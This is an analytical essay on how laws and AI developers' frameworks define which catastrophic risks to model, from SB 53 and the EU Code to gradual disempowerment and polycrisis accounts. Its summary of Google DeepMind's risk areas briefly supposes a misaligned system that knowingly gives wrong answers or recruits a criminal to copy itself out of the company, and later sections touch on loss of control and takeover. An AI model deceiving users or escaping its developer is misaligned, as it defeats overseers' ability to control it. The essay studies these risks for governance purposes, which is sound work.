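New York's RAISE Act adds little to the range of risks developers must consider. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from a model's own criminal conduct, if it caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. An important remaining difference is the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California.

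Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If Congress gave it the power to do so, a standing board could revise its view of the dangers more easily than a legislature can amend a definition. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Both sponsors are Democrats, and Uuk notes that their party has just won both chambers, which makes a new version more likely to pass.

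### The six cases under each law

The European and Californian rules often give different results for the six cases on which the companies' criteria differed. The table gives a plain reading of each text, but regulators or courts might interpret the texts differently.

| Case | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon | In: compulsory | In, if the model gives expert-level help that isn't publicly available |
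| A cyberattack shuts down a power grid | In: compulsory | In only if the model acts without meaningful oversight and the harm is large enough |
| Automated research upsets the balance of power | Possible, through the search | Out: no listed cause |
| AI speeds up a nuclear crisis | Doubtful: may not stem from one model | Out: no listed cause |
| People gradually lose influence to AI systems | Possible, through the search | Out: no listed cause and no single incident |
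| Climate change destabilises states | Out as a separate risk, but can affect the analysis of others | Out |

Both laws cover the novice with a biological weapon, which also passed every company's test. The EU Code differs most from SB 53 on the shift in power and the gradual loss of influence. For both of these risks, "possible" means that a company could include the risk but does not have to. A regulator who disagreed with an omission would have to show that the company's search for risks was inadequate, which is harder than showing that it left out a risk it was required to include.

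### How companies reconcile the law with their own lists

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework names the same four areas of risk that the Code requires developers to consider: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

That match explains how manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion, without the company having to change its own criteria. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks, and says this includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements.

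Anthropic also separates the two tasks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy does not adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk and leaves laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". The company wants the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation. This is reasonable because a policy organised around a 50-death threshold could draw attention away from much larger dangers.

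When a company keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, outsiders must read both to find out what it assesses. The separation may also affect which promises the state can enforce. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53. If that framework is narrow, the company's broader voluntary commitments may fall outside this duty. The state could argue that the voluntary policy counts too, because the law defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Either way, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages those risks.

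### Broader categories in public assessments

Non-binding expert assessments can cover more risks than a law does. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last category covers the effects of widespread AI use on society, including on jobs and human autonomy. EU law uses the term "systemic risk" differently. The EU Code treats a biological attack as a systemic risk, but the International AI Safety Report would class it as malicious use.

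*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, sorts AI risks into five categories: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, the failure of critical systems, "social cognition and structural risks", and catastrophic and existential risks. The structural category covers changes to employment, education and independent judgment that build up over years "rather than appearing in a single incident". California's definition excludes harm that builds up this way.

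The evidence for structural harm is still limited. Qiao and colleagues cite Bank of Korea research which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with industries highly exposed to AI accounting for 268,000 of that decline. The Bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring. Qiao and colleagues also cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who used an AI tutor that could give direct answers did better during practice, but once they lost access, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used it.

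Neither finding describes a catastrophe, and Qiao and colleagues rate the current harm from structural risks as limited, so the inclusion of these risks in a public assessment is weak support for adding them to a company's list of catastrophic risks. For harms that accumulate slowly, the report recommends long-term monitoring and adjustments to training, teaching and support for people changing jobs, most of which an AI developer doesn't control. But for severe harms that are hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release and thresholds set in advance, much as companies' frameworks already do.

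This broad assessment acknowledges that military uses of frontier AI pose serious risks but does not examine them, so a developer could not rely on it to understand how AI might affect a war.

Public assessments can still influence what the law requires. Under the EU Code, a company searching for further risks must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the November report, also chairs the Scientific Panel. If the panel told signatories that a structural risk deserved attention, they would have to consider that, but they could still conclude that the risk did not qualify.

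## The case for a narrow scope

Most frontier safety frameworks already keep to a few dangers. They concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only a minority add others, such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. A defender of this practice could argue as follows:

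1. A developer writes threat models to guide its own decisions about training, safeguards and release.
2. It can change a pathway only where its own technology plays a clear and necessary part.
3. Only on those pathways can it run tests and set thresholds.
4. Its researchers have limited time, so every extra pathway takes attention from the most serious ones.
5. Estimates for long causal chains are too uncertain to guide a decision.
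6. A private company has neither the mandate nor the expertise to judge relations between states.
7. Therefore, a developer should model only pathways in which its own technology plays a clear and necessary part.

The technology is "necessary" if the harm would not happen without it, or would be much smaller. A war that would have broken out anyway does not meet this condition, even if both armies use AI. Premises 2 to 6 give five separate reasons for the conclusion, so it could still hold if one or two of them were wrong. The conclusion limits which pathways a developer models, but it doesn't settle whether a war can be a driver within a qualifying pathway.

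### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published example of a narrow programme, Google DeepMind's plan to prevent harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. The paper groups dangers by the kind of remedy each needs, which depends largely on who, if anyone, intends harm. A cyberattack could therefore fall into more than one group.

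| Risk area | What happens | Example | Covered by the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line that needs maintenance | No |
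| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | People gradually hand political and economic control to AI systems | No |

These areas can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

Shah and colleagues leave AI mistakes out of scope because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to prevent most severe ones. They think it might fail if an AI system doing research invents something dangerous without recognising the danger, or if armies under competitive pressure deploy a system despite the risks. In the military case, rivalry between states is a driver that helps determine whether one system's error becomes a disaster, even though the category concerns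 a single system.

The programme excludes structural risks for several reasons. These risks often need separate approaches, and many need new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to create. People may also disagree politically about what would count as a solution. The causes act over a long period, so in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them. Shah and colleagues still expect their research to help indirectly, since governments can more easily regulate how models behave if developers know how to make models meet a given standard.

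The argument about time conflicts with another part of the paper. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will automate research and speed up its own development, leaving very little time to notice problems and react. They propose giving AI systems more of the safety work. That might help researchers keep up, but it would not make legislation or international negotiation much faster. If progress accelerates as they think it might, some structural harms could arrive before the institutions meant to prevent them are in place.

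Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Google's Safety Plan* praised Google for describing the whole problem, including the parts it would not work on. He accepted that the company can identify some problems it is not in a position to solve, but objected that the four areas classify harm by fault, which is a poor guide to causes. For example, someone might rely on an AI system's advice until they can no longer run their own life, though neither they nor the system did anything recognisably wrong. Shah and colleagues do list some harms to individuals under structural risks, but their main definition requires several people, organisations or systems to be involved.

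Google DeepMind has since done technical work on one kind of structural risk. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first emerge from groups of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. It proposes confining such agents to controlled markets with audits, reputation systems and human oversight. The proposal is untested, but it suggests that a developer can do technical work on some harms that arise from interaction.

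### Control

A company can withhold a dangerous model, but it can't prevent a drought or end a war. On the narrow view, modelling such events describes a danger without giving the company any decision to make.

Other industries have to plan for hazards they cannot prevent. US regulations require safety equipment in nuclear power plants to withstand earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and tsunamis. Designers must consider the most severe events on record for the area and add a margin, because the record is short and imprecise. Plant operators can prepare by anchoring pipes and putting backup generators above the likely flood level. Engineers likewise size the spillways of large dams for extreme floods.

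Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because a developer can prepare for a war it can't prevent. If war made foreign intelligence services more determined to steal an advanced model, the developer could limit how many employees have access to it. General standards for risk management already allow for this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an organisation setting the scope of its analysis should describe the external context, including broader social, economic and political factors.

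Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that a nuclear operator studies how an earthquake would affect its own plant and doesn't need a theory of the earthquake's effects on the national economy. The operator also has better data than an AI company, because geologists have measured many earthquakes, while wars between major powers are rare and differ greatly from one another. A rival government may also respond to an AI company's plans, whereas an earthquake doesn't respond to the operator's.

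These differences justify limiting how much of the outside world a company models. It could include external hazards that would affect its systems, their users or its safeguards, if it could do something about those effects. A threat model for theft would then include a war, but not a general forecast of famine. This scope is still fairly narrow, but a company couldn't ignore a hazard just because the hazard is outside its control.

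### Measurement

A company can run experiments on its own model. The Frontier Model Forum considers the risks in current frameworks especially well suited to methods from safety engineering, such as setting thresholds and testing how well safeguards work. A company can decide in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard, and outsiders can later ask whether it kept that commitment.

Shah and colleagues give a further reason to draw the system boundary around the model. They define misalignment as a property of the AI system, so a researcher can in principle assess it by examining how the system responds to inputs. Assessing misuse, mistakes or structural risks also requires knowing how people use the system and what surrounds it, which are harder to study by experiment.

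A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. AI developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do and treat capability as a proxy for risk. They seldom set limits on the risk itself, as American aviation authorities do when they require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds often leave out external factors, such as the number and kind of attackers, which can change the risk while the model's score stays the same.

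Recent experience also casts doubt on how well the narrow tests work. Anthropic has become increasingly uncertain about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, according to AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how, by that month, the company's models scored so highly on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer measure further gains in capability.

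METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low, with access to additional material that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its finding, and criticised the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of evidence. This doesn't show that the risk was high, but the threat model concerned Anthropic's own systems, so it should have been among the easier cases to measure.

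The best reply is that METR could find these faults because Anthropic had made a specific claim about one model. A reviewer would have found it much harder to check a claim that the company's products made a war slightly more likely. That is a good reason to base release decisions on tests where tests exist. It doesn't justify leaving out everything untested, because the decision still depends on assumptions about attackers and users, which are harder to check if they are unstated.

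### Concentration

Anthropic defends its short list of threats by arguing that focusing on a few well-studied ones produces sturdier safeguards that can be partly reused against others. The clearest example is strong security for a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which protects against theft whatever the thief plans to do with the model. Meta makes a similar argument in the part of its framework that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, preferring to focus on urgent catastrophic outcomes rather than spread its efforts across theoretical ones.

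Anthropic's researchers also study child safety, political bias and the effects of AI on jobs, but the company concentrates its most demanding analysis on a few threats. Even with that focus, its August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages for three threat models, counting chemical and biological weapons as one, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. The report sets out the threat model for misalignment formally, but the post describes the other two as less formalised. If Anthropic can't treat three threats in equal depth, it has some reason to hesitate before adding a fourth.

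The same report also contains evidence against a short list. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Offensive cyber capability was the largest single cause of change in the report, according to the commentary on it, although cyberattack is not on the company's list. A company that studies only a few dangers may misjudge even those, because dangers can affect one another.

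Focusing on a few threats also didn't prevent a serious lapse in protection against one of those Anthropic studies most closely. The Next Web reports that the eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters began as soon as it deployed models with them. Someone who favours a narrow scope could argue that a company with more threats to watch would have taken even longer to close the gap. One incident isn't enough to show which view is right.

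A full threat model for every international crisis would take experts away from biology and security, but a yearly review of whether war or political instability should change the assumptions about attackers would take far less time. The company might learn more from the first few days of that review than from another week on a threat it has studied for years. Limited resources therefore justify spending much less effort on outside conditions than on the company's own models, but they don't justify ignoring those conditions.

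### Speculation

AI developers have few past disasters to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" when they assess routes to harm. Assessments become more speculative with each step in a route, because the uncertainties multiply.

Suppose a severe drought has struck a fragile state, and an analyst imagines five further steps:

1. The drought causes a food crisis.
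2. The crisis brings down the government.
3. An armed group seizes a state laboratory.
4. The group uses an AI model to make a dangerous pathogen.
5. The group releases it and starts a pandemic.

The analyst gives each step a 30% chance, assuming the previous one has happened. The chance of the whole chain is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 in 410. Suppose the analyst knows each figure only to within a factor of two, so the true chance of any step could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. The table shows the chance of the whole chain if every step is at 15% and if every step is at 60%.

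| Steps at 60% | Steps at 15% | Combinations | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 51 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 in 210 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 in 820 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 13,000 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 1,024. A 1 in 13 chance of a pandemic would be an emergency, while a 1 in 13,000 chance might matter less than many other dangers. With a range this wide, the analyst can't rank the pathway against the others on the company's list.

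However, the extremes occur only if every error is in the same direction. If each step's probability is equally likely to be 60% or 15%, and the errors are independent, 20 of the 32 combinations give a result within about a factor of two of the original estimate. The average over all 32 is about 1 in 135, roughly three times the original estimate, because the high results raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to treat a risk as zero.

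The errors may not be independent, though. An analyst who exaggerates the state's fragility will probably overestimate both the chance that the government falls and the chance that an armed group seizes a laboratory. If all five errors always moved together, only the first and last rows of the table would remain. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each extra step can only make the whole story less likely. The argument from speculation is strongest against chains like this one, which nobody has tested and a single analyst might have invented.

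This argument works less well as a defence of existing threat models, because they also involve long chains of events. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon has to get useful help from a model, obtain materials, produce the pathogen and release it. Developers can test the first step fairly well but know much less about the others. A driver also need not add a step to the chain. In the earlier pandemic example, war changed only the number of attempts, and any estimate of that number already depends on an assumption about war.

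A company can also learn from a scenario without knowing how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues describe Robust Decision Making, a method that planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures, using several measures of success. A developer could use it to compare two security plans in futures with and without a war and see which plan performs acceptably in most of them. The method can show whether a safeguard would fail if the five-step chain occurred, but not whether the chain deserves more money than another threat. It also remains largely untested for frontier AI.

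### Legitimacy

Nobody elected the leaders of AI companies to decide which governments are dangerous, and knowing how to train models does not qualify them to predict what those governments will do. The Frontier Model Forum observes that countries generally agree about the dangers covered by current frameworks, but that culture may affect how people see other risks from AI. It also holds that decisions about acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit need public discussion. A company that limits its threat models to widely recognised dangers makes fewer political judgements on other people's behalf.

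Companies also have an interest in what their threat models conclude. A company that includes international rivalry in its threat model may conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead, and then use that conclusion to justify building faster. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as publishing safety methods and advising governments on export controls. It denied that this position was worth preserving whatever the consequences, but said it would be hard to regain. It also acknowledged that it might have to rely more on this argument if the risks from its models rose.

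The argument could be correct, but the company making it would benefit if others accepted it. Geopolitical threat models would make this conflict of interest worse. If a company counted a rival country's lead in AI as a catastrophe in its own right, it could present almost any release as a way to reduce risk.

However, companies already make geopolitical judgements. Anthropic's threat model for automated research includes disruption to the balance of power between nations, and advice on export controls depends on a view about which countries should have advanced chips. If a safety framework left such views out, they would still influence decisions but would be harder for outsiders to examine.

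Publication would help, but it wouldn't give a company a mandate, and officials who depend on the company for technical advice might give its political views too much weight. The lack of expertise is easier to remedy, since a developer can use outside forecasts much as a nuclear operator uses geologists' estimates. The lack of a mandate matters most when a company uses a political judgement to relax its own precautions, such as by weakening its safeguards because it fears a rival, since the public then bears much of the risk. A developer that improves its security because it expects a war bears most of the loss itself if the forecast is wrong.

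## The case for a broad scope

The case for a narrow scope starts from what a developer can test and change. The case for a broad scope starts from the catastrophes and asks whether all of them would involve a dangerous model. A defender of the broad view could argue as follows:

1. Some catastrophes would come from harms that build up over years, or from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems.
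2. Such a catastrophe need not depend on any one model having a dangerous capability.
3. A developer that looks only for dangerous capabilities will therefore miss it.
4. Developers contribute to these catastrophes and hold evidence about them that few others have.
5. Therefore, developers should include them in their threat models.

Unlike the narrow argument, this one depends on all its premises. Premises 1 to 3 form a chain, and the conclusion also depends on premise 4, because a company has little reason to model a danger that it neither affects nor knows anything about.

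### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a malicious person uses a system or the system fails, but earlier steps may matter more. According to one prominent account, European railways helped cause the First World War. Their interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even defensive states towards war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed.

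In many situations, the risk would stay about the same even if one person or company behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They call this view of risk "structural", and it covers both how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment affects the risks from AI.

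AI can change the conditions under which people make decisions. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. If AI helped a rival track those submarines, the state might fear losing them and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A resulting war might not involve any AI system, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

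Existing conditions can also make AI more dangerous. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

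The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped write, concludes that "structural" describes a perspective on any risk and that it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author doubted that the label was needed, since things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of the three.

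If structure is a way of looking at risks, a developer can apply it to its existing threat models without adding new ones. For each model, the developer would ask which incentives, including those inside the company, make the dangerous step more likely. Google DeepMind's programme instead treats structural risks as a separate group, which makes them easier to leave out.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

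Structural causes can produce a sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war, but other accounts describe a slower process. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an abrupt event ends or permanently cripples civilisation, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, various AI systems cause separate disruptions that society could survive individually. The disruptions spread between connected parts of society, such as markets and governments, and amplify one another. Each one leaves society less able to recover, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

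Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

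The trigger in this scenario is a cyberattack, which several developers already test for, so the scenario supports only a weaker version of premise 2. A dangerous capability is part of the pathway, but the number of deaths depends on the state of society, which model tests don't measure.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no trigger. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems can't function without human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US economic output for more than a century. The argument then runs as follows:

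1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and companies that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
2. Households earn less of the economy's income, so businesses have less reason to produce what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers. Like some states that live on oil revenue, they have less need to answer to their citizens.
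4. Automated surveillance and policing make protest less effective, while AI-generated culture changes what people believe and value.
5. People can no longer direct resources or influence important decisions, and they can't regain that power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to correct another can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state redistributes AI profits, for example, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the extreme version, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they can't meet their basic needs.

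*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a model in which AI causes several distinct harms, their combined effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects, and the result is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond to other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, while repeated emergencies use up money and staff. Wealthy people who can protect themselves have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

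| Account | What drives the harm | How it ends | What the authors claim to have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Incentives that push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful choices | No particular ending | A focus on misuse and accidents misses important causes |
| Accumulative catastrophe | Many AI-related disruptions that leave society fragile | A shock causes irreversible collapse | This is a distinct route to catastrophe and needs different governance |
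| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state | People permanently lose influence, with no need for a collapse | Incremental progress in AI poses a substantial risk of this outcome |
| Polycrisis | Harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to many AI systems, or an easier AI takeover | The route is plausible enough to explore further |

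The accounts also rest on different assumptions about AI. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires systems that can replace people in nearly every role, whereas Kasirzadeh's requires only widespread systems that together cause enough damage. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at first, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI system has insatiable goals. One of the outcomes he describes is still a conventional takeover, which becomes easier once society has weakened.

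### A loop of three harms

The following example combines disinformation, weakened institutions and concentrated wealth. Suppose a political movement uses AI to send millions of voters personalized false stories about their country's tax and competition authorities.

1. Voters begin to distrust accurate sources along with false ones, and legislators can't agree on basic facts.
2. The legislature cuts the authorities' budgets and fails to pass new rules for AI companies.
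3. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI companies. The weakened authorities neither tax the gains effectively nor break up the largest firms.
4. People who have lost income and status grow alienated and believe false stories more readily. The owners can buy private healthcare and security, so they have little reason to repair public institutions, and some of them fund more disinformation.

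The process then returns to the first step with more disinformation. A simple model shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Let *a* be the institutional damage caused by one unit of disinformation, *b* the concentration of wealth caused by one unit of that damage, and *c* the new disinformation caused by one unit of concentration. For each unit of disinformation, one trip around the loop adds *r* = *a* × *b* × *c* units. After many trips, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1.

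| Strength of each link | *r* | Total disinformation per initial unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | Grows until something outside the loop stops it |

An analyst who studied disinformation alone would count only the initial unit. The developer's products also contribute by writing the false stories and automating the work. A safety test might detect the first contribution if it measured persuasion, but it would be unlikely to flag the second, because customers pay for a model that does office work well.

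A sceptic can draw two good replies from the same model. First, small changes in the links produce very different totals, and nobody can measure the links precisely. Second, society needs to weaken only one link to reduce the total substantially. If all three links are at 0.95, halving any one reduces the total from 7.0 to 1.75.

The first link may currently be weak. In early 2025, Bales judged AI-generated text to be roughly as persuasive as human writing, but thought disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. Even a strong loop might produce only a badly governed and very unequal country. For an existential catastrophe to occur, the powerful would also have to make their position permanent, perhaps with surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Bales calls each of his routes to that point speculative.

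### Testability

Premise 1 is hard to disprove. If society is still working well in 2040, a proponent can say that the harms are still accumulating. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that nobody could track or predict so many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for systems that monitor critical thresholds and early warnings. But she leaves setting those thresholds to other work and acknowledges that the warning signs are still an open question. Until someone specifies both, almost any trend could seem to fit the theory.

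Kulveit and colleagues make their account easier to test by proposing measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of popular culture created by people. If AI took over much of the world's work and labour still earned about 60% of income, the economic part of their argument would look doubtful. They concede, however, that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point, and they list the tipping points as a question for research.

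Historical evidence gives premise 1 only limited support, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that a shock could cause an irreversible collapse, since economies and supply chains kept functioning.

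Bales sets a lower standard of proof. He compares the exercise to NASA's studies of how a space mission might fail, in which engineers investigate plausible failures without first proving that they will happen. That standard suits deciding what to investigate, but it is too low for deciding to withhold a model, because a company could never act on every plausible scenario. Bales also sets aside most of AI's possible benefits, such as better cyber defence, to examine the worst cases, so his argument can't show whether AI would make society more fragile overall.

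### Self-correction

A slow harm gives people time to notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only feedback that makes the danger worse and for treating society as a passive audience. He cites the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

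Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union's labour protections might reduce the harm from job losses, while China's government could control deployment more tightly. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to happen despite these differences.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind those that didn't. They also argue that the usual means of correction would weaken, since strikes, for example, lose force when employers don't need workers.

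*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a similar reply. It argues that once AI systems allocate public resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions gradually remove it. Better oversight would then be hard to introduce because the institutions are cutting oversight. This reply depends on AI already having a large role in government. It doesn't explain why people would fail to object before that point, when their votes and labour still counted.

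Resistance may not be reassuring either, because the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. If he is right, a smooth loss of power is less likely, but other dangers become possible. A useful model of slow harm may then need more sociology and history than the existing accounts contain.

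### Indirect causes

Premises 2 and 3 concern what company frameworks leave out. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that was "directly caused" by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that this definition missed two kinds of danger.

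Some risks come from groups of models. An attacker might combine several models that each passed a safety test, or widespread automation might do damage that no single system could do. Other risks come from indirect causes. AI might intensify an arms race that ends in war, or help to spread misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact and using statistical methods to trace long causal chains. She warned that the simulations might not match the real world and that predicting distant effects would be enormously complex.

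Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. Its current plain-meaning definition no longer requires direct causation, and the policy recognises that the overall risk depends on many developers. But the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons still depend on what an AI system could help someone do.

Other frameworks are just as uneven. The EU Code allows for interactions between AI systems, while OpenAI's measurability criterion would still exclude most slow and indirect harms. No framework discussed so far sets a threshold for the combined effect of several companies' models on society.

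One problem with such a threshold is that AI's share of the cause is often unclear. Inequality, disinformation and distrust of government all existed before modern AI. Historians still disagree about how much railways contributed to the First World War, so a company is unlikely to settle how much its models contributed to a country's political decline. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can reply, correctly, that AI may raise a risk even if nobody knows by how much, but this doesn't tell a developer which of many partial causes deserves attention.

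Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how a company might handle uncertain causes. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the change and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. No particular model has to pass a test, and the company doesn't have to prove that automation caused the change. A similar rule for social harms would be harder to write, because the indicators of trust in institutions are rougher than the benchmarks for AI progress. Still, the example weakens the claim that a framework can set thresholds only for the capabilities of a single model.

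### Evidence and responsibility

Premise 4 has the best direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Software grouped and summarised the conversations without exposing private chats. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

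The most common kind of severe case, a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, so a company that trains its models on user ratings could encourage the problem.

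This is still far from evidence of gradual disempowerment. The study mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a permanent change in whole societies. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less faithfully, but they did not test this. Two of the study's four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it isn't an independent check on that theory.

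Developers also see deliberate misuse that could contribute to a polycrisis. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers influence operations, surveillance and other abuses that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected notable and novel cases, so the report can't show how common these activities are. It also can't show whether they changed anyone's beliefs. Outsiders would need access to the underlying data to find out.

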